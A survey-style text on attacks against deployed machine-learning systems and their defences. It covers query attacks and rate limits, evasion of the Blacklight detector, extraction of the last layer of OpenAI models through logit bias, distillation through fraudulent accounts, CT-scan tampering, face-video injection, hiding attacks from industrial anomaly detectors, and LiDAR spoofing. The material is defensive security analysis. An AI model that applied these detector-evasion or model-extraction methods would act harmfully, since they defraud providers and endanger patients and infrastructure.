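If a service charges for every query, splitting an attack over many accounts doesn't reduce the total cost. But ordinary prices are low. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the rate that Ilyas and colleagues gave for a commercial image filter, 10,000 queries cost $24. Raising that to $10,000 would mean charging $1 per query, and a customer with a million photographs to sort would then pay $1 million. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on model copying, describes a proposal to make the caller's machine do extra computation for each query instead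 of relying on price. This leaves the answers unchanged, but it will barely slow an attacker who has many computers.

### Labels instead of scores

An attacker who can't see confidence scores has to work from labels. At 100 queries a day from each of 100 accounts, the median targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues would take nine months with labels alone, compared with just over a day with scores.

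The protection is much weaker when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran untargeted attacks on a 50-layer ImageNet network until the median change per pixel value was 8/255. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries. RayS, which moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and tries reversing the direction for whole rectangles, needed 328. A single account limited to 100 queries a day could complete the RayS attack in four days.

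Removing scores makes the service less useful to honest customers. A moderation team, for instance, might send every picture with a score below 80% to a human reviewer, which it can't do with labels alone. Showing only the top label's score is a compromise, but in tests by Ilyas and colleagues it made the attack take only about four times as long. Other proposals distort answers only near the decision boundary or for users who seem to be copying the model. According to *Let Them Steal*, stronger distortion harms ordinary users more, which makes these schemes hard to deploy where quality matters.

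### Counting the queries that get an attacker caught

A total query count treats every query as equally risky. On a social network this is plainly wrong, because a holiday photograph attracts no attention while a picture that the filter recognises as forbidden can cost the uploader their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a different measure of an attack's cost:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

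Q_total is the total number of queries, and each has a small cost, c₀. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the filter classifies as bad, and each of these has an extra cost, c_flagged. One guess, based on the published limits of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

Existing attacks do badly on this measure. In the ImageNet tests, half or more of their queries were flagged, including 244 of 328 for RayS. Part of the reason is that a binary search between a harmless image and the forbidden one lands on the forbidden side about half the time. With 1,000 possible positions, a binary search takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves forward one position at a time needs up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Moving in large steps and then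 in small ones takes at most about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this idea on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The detector did not penalise flagged pictures, but some platforms do penalise violations. Meta, for example, restricts an account for a day after seven. Under a similar rule, if each account allows seven flagged queries, the ordinary attack would require 25 accounts and the stealthy one 12.

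Combining that allowance with a rate limit changes which attack is best. The next table applies both limits to OPT, an older label-only attack, using query counts derived from the paper's ImageNet results. Each account can make 100 queries a day and stays active through seven flagged queries.

| Version of OPT | Flagged queries | Other queries | Accounts needed | Time with those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
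| Original | 4,975 | 4,756 | 711 | A few hours' worth of quota |
| Large steps, then small | about 1,216 | about 22,000 | 174 | 1.3 days |
| Small steps only | 686 | about 1.7 million | 98 | 171 days |

The stealthiest version needs the fewest accounts but takes almost half a year, so most attackers would prefer the middle version. Banning offenders without limiting volume does little to restrict harmless-looking queries, while limiting volume alone lets attackers fail as often as they like. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the stealthy attacks, which can generate millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and proposes attacks that take both kinds of query into account.

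Banning also excludes honest users. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent pictures, someone who uploads 700 of them will get seven violations on average.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

Another weakness of query attacks is that they submit many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each query on its own. The defence kept a history of each account's queries (hence "stateful") and banned accounts whose queries were too alike, so an attacker could evade it by spreading the queries over many accounts.

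Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, closed that gap with a single history for all accounts. Blacklight processes each image in three steps.

1. **Round the pixel values.** This erases very small changes.
2. **Compute a fingerprint.** The system lays the values out in a line and takes every run of, say, 20 neighbouring values. It turns each run into a hash, a number that reveals nothing about the values behind it, and keeps 50 of these.
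3. **Compare.** If the fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with any stored fingerprint, the system rejects the query.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 such runs. Changing one value affects at most 20 of them, so on average fewer than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint changes. The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs share almost no hashes. The hashing also uses a secret number, so an attacker cannot work out in advance which hashes an image will produce.

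Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five query attacks on four image tasks. It usually detected an attack after two to six queries, although one attack that starts from a very different picture took up to about 40 to detect. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues chose to reject queries rather than ban accounts because determined attackers have spare accounts and a mistaken rejection does an honest user little harm.

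In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight and three other detectors against attackers who adapt. A rejection shows an attacker that two queries were too similar, and the attacker can use this to choose later queries that avoid detection. Adapting attacks in this way raised their success rates on several datasets from almost 0% to almost 100%, at query budgets the researchers considered reasonable. The detectors ran normally throughout, including the ones that ban accounts. The team's attempts to repair the detectors didn't help much.

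Such detectors are still useful because they stop anyone who runs a published attack unchanged. But the earlier figure of 0% is weak evidence of how well they resist a skilled opponent, because it came from tests against attackers who weren't trying to avoid the detector or who tried only simple disguises.

Making the detector stricter by lowering its similarity threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how many attack queries a broad class of detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. Some customers also send nearly identical pictures all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which both Blacklight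 and the 2019 scheme might treat as an attack.

### Two settings that exposed a model's last layer

Attackers can also use an interface to steal the model itself, which is called model extraction. A complete copy would give them the weights, making every white-box attack possible. An approximate copy is still useful as a surrogate. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed on commercial models from OpenAI that small details of the interface can decide how much leaks.

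A language model picks each next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of l tokens. Its last layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to give every token a score, called a logit. The model's width, h, is much smaller than l. The LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

This difference in size reveals the width. If h = 2 and l = 3, each prompt produces three logits computed from only two numbers, so every possible list of logits lies on the same plane. Once the attacker has two independent lists, any further list is a combination of those two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists from different prompts until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is h. The same data also reveal W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

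No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. An attacker could combine the two to work out the differences between logits. If the most likely token has a logit of 5 and an obscure one has −2, adding 20 to the obscure token's logit raises it to 18 and puts the token in the top five. Its logprob is then 13 higher than the other token's, and subtracting the 20 gives −7, the original difference between the logits. Each query measured four tokens in this way.

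| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that the widths were right. Price was no obstacle to the attack, but a limit on query volume could have been. Finding ada's width took up to two million queries, and one account limited to 100 a day would need 55 years to send that many.

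After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt. That combination had exposed logprobs for every prompt token at once.

The defences the paper lists differ in how well they stop the attack and how much they affect ordinary users. Removing the logit bias would stop the attack, but customers use that setting to keep answers within a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still block the attack. Hiding the logprobs while keeping the bias would only increase the number of queries needed, from 0.25 per logit with logprobs to 3.7 for the most efficient attack without them. Adding noise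 to the outputs would make them less useful to everyone. Limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt would work only if the provider pooled the queries of all its users, at some risk to their privacy.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the layers behind it. The attack recovers only one layer of many, so it doesn't on its own give an attacker the gradient of a commercial model.

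### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

A copier who doesn't need the actual weights can train another model on the target's answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It works even through an interface that returns only text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, 2026) compares six extraction attacks and ten defences on text-only interfaces, and also tests copiers who paraphrase the answers before training on them.

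Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI firms. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The Chinese government has rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

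The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a limit of 100 a day would allow within a week. A limit tight enough to stop them would have stopped many ordinary customers first. Banning accounts didn't end the campaigns either, because new accounts replaced the banned ones. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

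A detector like Blacklight would help little here, because someone copying a model wants varied answers and has no reason to send near-duplicates of one input. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query looks plausible by itself and that suspicion can only build up over a period of traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers such monitoring worthwhile but calls it "a filter, not a wall". The monitoring detects groups of accounts that change topic together, so a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks the same as someone copying it.

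In addition to examining the text of queries, Anthropic linked accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other request data. It has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that model copiers had used most, so honest students and founders now face those checks too.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that the final answer leaves out. The company traced the activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary interactions, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption. Hiding an output therefore protects it only as long as no permitted query can reveal it.

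Copiers can also avoid the provider's account checks by using someone else's access. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI complained of third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. A 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, adds that copiers share premium subscriptions among teams and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Shared subscriptions also weaken price as a defence, because a flat fee doesn't rise with every query. Tom's Hardware reports that some buyers purchase logs of legitimate users' past conversations, and no limit on accounts can prevent this.

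Better detection may still greatly reduce the damage. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate and presumably covers only the harvesting it can recognise. If the estimate is accurate, a copier would need 10 to 100 times as much effort to collect the same data, assuming the campaign could grow that much without becoming easier to detect.

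### Replacing the model regularly

Replacing a model frequently limits how long an attacker can query each version. If the operator installs a new model every 30 days and allows each account 100 queries a day, an attacker with one account gets 3,000 answers from each version. That is too few for an attack that needs 10,000, but four accounts would be enough. Frequent replacement therefore adds little protection unless accounts are hard to obtain.

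Releasing a new version of a model doesn't necessarily make the attacker start again. Successive versions are often similar, so an adversarial example for the old one may still work on the new one or need only a short search to repair it. Changing the architecture and the training data sets the attacker back more than retraining the same network on slightly newer images. However, customers prefer the smaller change, because they have to test their own software again after each large one.

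Replacing a model can even help those who are copying it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the copiers redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. They could still use the answers they had collected from the old model, and they now had a better model to copy.

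## Altering data between the sensor and the model

In a digital injection, the attacker replaces or alters data after the sensor captures it and before the model receives it. The camera or scanner itself works normally. Account checks and rate limits have no effect on this attack because the attacker sends no queries.

Most laboratory perturbations require this kind of access. With a limit of ε = 8/255, a perturbation changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range, and its effect depends on the exact pattern. For example, a perturbation might add 8 to one pixel and subtract 8 from the next. If somebody prints the image and photographs it slightly out of focus, each recorded pixel averages several printed ones, and the changes cancel. An attacker who writes the pixel values directly avoids this problem, unless software rescales the image afterwards.

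In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on full access to deployed systems with millions of users to conclude that most relevant attackers cannot make such small changes to a model's inputs. They also point out that an attacker who can write the pixels directly can replace the whole image. Subtle changes are therefore useful mainly when something else constrains the attacker, such as a person who also looks at the image or other sensors that the false data must agree with.

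Four kinds of foothold give write access after capture.

| Foothold | What the attacker can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on a device that captures, processes or displays data | Everything that passes through the device | The attacker must infect each device separately |
| A false camera driver, which is software that poses as a camera | The whole video feed of one phone or computer | It affects only that device, which is often the attacker's own |
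| A position on the network between sensor and model | Data that crosses that link | Encryption and authentication, where operators use them |
| A compromised data store | Stored files that the model has yet to process | It comes too late for data the model has already processed |

### Hospital scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* how an attacker could add signs of lung cancer to a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image) or remove them. A CT scanner sends its images over the hospital's network to a central archive, and radiologists open them from there. An attacker can alter a scan in the archive, on a radiologist's computer or on the cable in between. The archive usually connects to the rest of the hospital's network, because doctors in other departments need the scans. Some archives are also open to the internet, and the researchers found 842 of them in a quick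 search.

With a hospital's permission, the team tested the cable by hiding a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the network. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors. Installing the computer took 30 seconds, and they could then control it from the waiting room. When they scanned a medical dummy, the scanner sent the image twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but wasn't. The archive's software supplier, which has more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals do not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

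The tampering software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and fills the gap with tissue that matches the surroundings. One neural network, trained on large nodules, adds cancer, and another, trained on tiny benign nodules, removes it. The change is large but confined to the cube, which contains about 33,000 of the full scan's roughly 157 million points. Training on free public scans took 26 hours per network on one graphics card. Altering a scan takes milliseconds, so the software can finish before a radiologist opens the file.

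Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were fakes. The researchers also ran the scans through a diagnostic model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

| Scans | Wrong diagnoses by radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the software |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| 20 unaltered | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

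These counts come from the paper's results for each patient. Mirsky and colleagues also give higher overall rates for removals, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. They write that the attack fooled the software completely, although the software caught four of the removals.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer. (Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%.) The 20 included only five scans of each kind, so each rate is based on 15 diagnoses.

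Write access alone was not enough to fool a specialist. In a separate test, the researchers used a program to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans. A radiologist looking for fakes recognised all ten, but also mislabelled three of the ten authentic scans.

The attack used no weights, scores or answers from the diagnostic model. It also did not depend on any quirk of that model, because the altered scan looks like the scan of a patient with cancer. A model that interprets the image correctly will still misdiagnose the patient, so training it to resist perturbations would help little. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the software as tampering with scanning equipment, but in the hospital test the scanner worked normally and the weak point was the cable.

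### Changing the medical record instead

An attacker who has broken into a hospital's systems may find it easier to alter the medical record than the images. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that altering the images undetected takes considerably more effort for the same result. Their example is a white-box attack, and the gap in effort is smaller for CT-GAN, which needs no knowledge of the model.

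The objection holds when the attacker can edit the record and nobody will look at the scan again. For example, an insurer might pay a claim based on a written report without opening the image. Someone who controls the server that holds the radiologists' reports can change the diagnosis there instead of forging a tumour.

An attacker who can reach only the image can't change the report instead. Mirsky's team hid a device between the scanner and the archive, a point that scans pass before anyone has written a report. However, within ten minutes the same device also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members, and some of those might have given access to the records too.

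A forged scan can also be harder to notice than a forged report. If the attacker edits the report, it no longer matches the scan, and a surgeon who opens the scan before operating may notice. The radiologist may also remember the case, and the record system may log who made the change. If the attacker instead alters the scan before the radiologist opens it, the radiologist reports what the altered scan shows, and every later document is consistent with it. The patient's next scan may expose the forgery unless the attacker alters that one too.

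In a remote identity check, a fraudster usually cannot access the organisation's records and can control only what appears to come from their own camera.

### Face checks on a fraudster's phone

Many banks and public offices verify customers remotely, relying on the camera in the customer's own phone. Software compares the customer's face with a stored photograph and checks for signs of a live person.

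In 2021, Chinese media reported that a group had exploited this to deceive a government tax platform. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal data and high-definition photographs on the black market. An app turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect said that they used a special phone whose camera did not start during the check, so the platform received the prepared video instead. The group's shell company then issued fake tax invoices with a total face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), which does not measure the group's profit or the state's loss.

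As far as the report indicates, only software examined the video, so the fraudsters could replace the whole feed with any convincing face and didn't need a subtle perturbation. The platform's test for a live person failed because the fraudsters had prepared the expected movements in advance. Asking for movements in an unpredictable order would make a fixed recording much less useful, but it wouldn't stop software that animates a face on demand.

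More recent cases suggest that forged face videos have become a commodity. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a criminal network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 of them. In Changsha, a student bought forgery tools online and helped steal over 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026). The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man who bought the data of 1.95 million people but stole only 15,996 yuan, from 23 accounts.

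These three accounts are AI-generated summaries, and they do not establish whether the fraudsters injected the videos or played them in front of a camera. They also omit the number of failed attempts, so they can't be used to estimate how often injection succeeds.

The distinction matters when an organisation chooses a product, because a test may cover only presentation attacks, in which somebody holds a photograph, mask or screen up to the camera. A product can pass such a test and still accept an injected video, which has no paper edges or screen glare to detect. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 covers testing for injection detection. Passing is evidence about the injection methods the laboratory tried, but a newer method may still get through.

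### Controlling some of a plant's sensors

In a water network, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors, run the pumps and report to a central control system. An anomaly detector in that system can check whether the readings are consistent with each other. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who manipulate the physical process and forge sensor readings to hide it. The Stuxnet malware had earlier slowed nuclear centrifuges and sent false readings to avoid detection.

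The detector is a neural network that has learned to reproduce readings from normal operation. Let dᵢ be the difference between the reading of sensor i and the network's reproduction of it. With n sensors, the detector raises an alarm when

(1/n) · Σ dᵢ² > θ,

where θ is a threshold based on normal data. In practice it also averages over a short period to avoid false alarms.

A few sensors can account for most of this sum. Suppose that θ is 0.01 and that 4 of 82 sensors have a squared difference of 0.5, while the other 78 have 0.005. The average is 0.029, so the alarm sounds. If the attacker rewrites the four readings so that they fit as well as the rest, the average falls to 0.005 and the alarm stays off. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the other differences don't change.)

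Erba and colleagues tested three ways of forging the readings:

- **Replay.** The attacker plays back readings from an earlier, normal day.
- **White-box.** The attacker knows the detector exactly and adjusts the most suspicious readings one at a time until the alarm would stop.
- **Black-box.** The attacker records normal traffic and trains a network on it, which then turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

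The black-box attacker can't practise on the real detector, because a failed attempt might set off the alarm. Instead, they learn how the plant normally behaves, which requires access to read the sensor data but not to the detector's output.

The researchers used a simulated water network with 43 sensors and a real test network with 82. The table shows the share of time under attack that the detector flagged, so a lower figure is better for the attacker.

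| Network | Sensors the attacker can write | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (60% without forgery) | All 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Simulated | Those on one PLC | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| Real (68% without forgery) | All 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| Real | Those on one PLC | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Attackers often needed to alter only a few sensors' readings. On the real network, the white-box attacker reduced detection from 68% to 12% with 4 of the 82 sensors, and did as well with 15 as with all 82. The black-box attacker did slightly better with 3 sensors than with all 82. But the researchers chose the sets of 3 and 15 to suit the attacker, whereas an intruder who breaks into one pumping station gets access only to the sensors connected there.

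Restricting what the attacker could read also improved detection, but only modestly. In the one-PLC tests in the table, the black-box attacker could still read every sensor. When the attacker could read only the sensors on that PLC, detection rose from 34% to 39% on the simulated network and from 36% to 45% on the real one.

Replay is much less dependable when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, because a replayed tank level may contradict the current flow reading. In one series of tests on the simulated network, replay set off more alarms than not concealing the attack at all, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay needs about 95% of the sensors. However, replay reduced detection to 36% in their one-PLC test on the same network, perhaps because readings from a single site at least agree with each other.

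The team also tried the white-box and black-box methods on the real network, with write access to every sensor. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the readings were unaltered, but none when they were forged. The black-box method computed each set of readings in about 5 milliseconds, far less than the ten seconds between measurements.

According to Erba and colleagues, this kind of detector can't use adversarial training because it is trained only on data from normal operation and has no examples of attacks. This makes it more important to keep intruders from altering the sensor data.

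### What each defence proves

Defences against injection provide different kinds of assurance, and each leaves something for the attacker to try.

| Defence | What it establishes | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted and authenticated link | Nobody without the keys changed the data between the two ends | Altering data before or after the link |
| Signature from the sensor | The data match what the sensor's key signed | Stealing the key, or putting a false scene in front of the sensor |
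| Device attestation | The device started with approved software | Exploiting a flaw in that software, or showing the camera a screen |
| Network segmentation | Nothing about the data, but fewer people and machines can reach it | Using a permitted connection, or entering the zone in person |
| Redundant sensors | A reading is consistent with enough others | Controlling too many of the sensors |

Encryption hides a message's content, while authentication attaches a code that only someone with the right key can compute, which lets the receiver detect changes to the message. Secure web connections normally provide both, but the hospital test showed that administrators need to check that connections meant to be secure actually are.

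Even a perfectly secure connection protects a scan only in transit, so malware on the scanner's workstation could alter the scan before sending it. If the scanner itself signs the scan, anyone with the scanner's public key can detect later changes, even after years in an archive. This protection works only if the software that opens the scan verifies the signature. The standard file format for medical images allows signatures, and some suppliers offer them, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use them.

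A valid signature doesn't prove that the data are recent or belong to the right patient. An attacker could replay old sensor readings if the signature didn't cover the time of measurement, or swap two patients' genuine scans if it didn't cover the patient's identity. Even legitimate processing, such as cropping or compression, invalidates an image's signature, so the operator has to verify the image before that step and protect the result afterwards. Raff and colleagues recommend also signing each training item and its label under one signature, so that nobody can change either unnoticed.

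Old industrial equipment often supports neither encryption nor authentication. Erba and colleagues accept that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attack at the plant level, but would hinder normal operation. Authentication wouldn't stop an intruder who has broken into the computer that runs the detector and changes the readings there.

A secure link also does little to help when the sender is the fraudster. With device attestation, protected hardware in the phone signs a statement about the software the phone is running, so the server can refuse modified phones. This might have blocked the phone used in the tax fraud. The fraudster could still point an unmodified phone at a screen, but the forged video would then have to look convincing through a real camera. The check also excludes some honest customers, such as people whose phones are too old to support it.

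Network segmentation could stop an infected office computer from reaching a hospital's image archive. But doctors outside radiology need the scans, so some connections must stay open, and an attacker may be able to use them. Segmentation would not have kept out the device used by Mirsky's team, which they had hidden inside the protected zone.

### Outvoting false readings

If some false readings will still get through, an operator can install extra sensors and compare their readings. For example, three sensors could measure the water level in a tank, and the control system could use the median, or middle, reading.

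| Readings in metres | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 (all true) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0, 2.1, **9.0** (one false) | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 2.1, **9.0**, **9.1** (two false) | 9.0 | 6.7 |

When a system takes the median of three sensor readings, one false reading can't move the result outside the range of the two true ones, however extreme it is. An attacker who controls two of the sensors can set the median to any value. If the system averages the readings instead, controlling one sensor is enough to shift the result by any amount.

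Most plants don't have three identical sensors for everything. They have different sensors for levels, flows and pressures, and physical laws connect the readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a control system can still recover the truth. They describe the plant by

x(t+1) = A·x(t) and y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

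The state x(t) lists the quantities that describe the plant at time t, such as the water levels. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes how the state determines the p sensor readings y(t). The attacker controls the same sensors throughout and adds e(t) to the readings, where e(t) can be any size for those sensors and is zero for the rest.

The system can recover the state after T rounds of readings, whichever q sensors the attacker controls, exactly when every nonzero z satisfies

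|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q.

Here z is the difference between two possible states, and supp(Cz) is the set of sensors whose readings differ between them. The later terms, up to exponent T − 1, add sensors that show a difference only after some time. Under this condition, any two states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over the T rounds. If three sensors measure the water level in one tank, a different level changes all three readings. Three is greater than 2q when q is 1 but not when q is 2, so the system can tolerate one false sensor but not two.

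An example shows why 2q differences are not enough. Suppose states a and b differ on only four sensors and the attacker controls two. If the first two sensors report the values for b and the other two report the values for a, the plant may be in state a with the first two sensors falsified, or in state b with the other two falsified. The data are identical in both cases, so no software can distinguish them.

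It follows that no system of this kind can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate any number below that limit, which means 1 false sensor out of three or four, 2 out of five and 40 out of 82. In the water network, only 4 false sensors out of 82 defeated the detector, but that detector checks an average error and doesn't try to work out which sensors are false. The theorem also assumes an exact linear model without measurement noise.

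Real plants may also be among the exceptions to "almost all", because many of their parts don't affect each other. If only two sensors respond to the level of a remote reservoir, one false reading makes that level ambiguous, even if the other 80 sensors are accurate. Checking whether a particular plant is an exception is also difficult, because the straightforward method can require testing 2ᵖ combinations for p sensors, which is impossible in practice for 82.

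A designer can also meet the condition without adding sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that changing how a local controller responds to the plant can often maximize the number of attacks the system can tolerate, while leaving the designer almost complete freedom to choose how the plant otherwise behaves. This works only if the attacker can't alter the local controller's own sensor readings.

In the theory, an attack on a sensor's communication link counts as an attack on the sensor. If three sensors report through the same PLC, an intruder who controls it can falsify all three readings, and taking the median offers no protection. Each sensor needs its own route to the control system, with separate equipment and passwords, so that one break-in can falsify only one reading.

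## Reaching the model through its sensors

Encryption and signatures can't stop anyone from changing what is in front of a camera. A carmaker can't restrict a self-driving car's camera to approved objects either, because the car has to respond to signs, vehicles and people that nobody registered in advance. Anyone who can stand beside the road therefore has some write access to the model's inputs. A warehouse operator can use a fence to limit who comes near its robots, but a carmaker can't limit who comes near its cars on a public street.

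Attackers can reach a model through its sensors by altering an object, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign, and letting the sensor record it accurately. They can also aim light, sound or radio waves at the sensor so that it records something false, which is called signal injection. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes that signal injection needs no physical contact with the sensor and does not interfere with the processing or transmission of its data.

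### What each method requires

Much of the research on signal injection concerns LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It times the echo of each pulse and calculates

distance = speed of light × time / 2.

The echo of a LiDAR pulse from an object 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Many such measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. If an attacker sends a laser pulse to the sensor, the LiDAR registers a point at the distance that matches the pulse's arrival time. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts the false pulse because it arrives through the same physical channel as a real echo.

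| Method | Where the attacker must be | Timing | Equipment | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker or printed sign | At the object, once | None | Printer | A similar model to use as a surrogate |
| Changing patterns on a screen | In a car just ahead of the target, throughout the attack | Patterns must follow the target's steering | Car with a screen and cameras | The model's weights or a similar model, and a map |
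| Laser that adds LiDAR points | Beside the road | Within nanoseconds | Laser, light receiver, aiming system | The LiDAR's exact scan pattern |
| Laser that erases LiDAR points | Beside the road, up to about 110 m away | None in the simplest version | Laser, infrared camera, aiming system | The LiDAR's height |
| Electromagnetic interference | Within a few metres | As long as the effect has to last | Antenna and signal source | How the sensor's circuits respond |
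| Sound | Close to the sensor | As long as the effect has to last | Directional speaker or ultrasonic source | The sensor's resonant frequency |
| False satellite signals | Within radio range | In step with the real signals | Programmable radio transmitter | The signals the receiver is currently getting |

Sound at the right pitch vibrates small motion sensors, such as those in a camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser then compensates for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, consider such attacks difficult outside the laboratory because they require a precisely aligned source close to the sensor. Background noise, shielding and how the sensor is mounted on the vehicle all change the result.

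Electromagnetic interference needs less careful aim but also works only at short range. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers drove behind or near a car and pointed an antenna at its LiDAR. Within 4 metres, they could hide objects more than 80% of the time. The target car moved at less than 10 km/h, and the car-following test consisted of five 40-metre runs.

Some of the knowledge an attacker needs is easy to get. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attacker who wants a vehicle to misjudge its own position. The attacker targets vehicles on fixed routes, such as driverless buses, and identifies the LiDAR model from its appearance or from documents. But the study assumes that the vehicle works out its position from LiDAR alone, without satellite signals or motion sensors.

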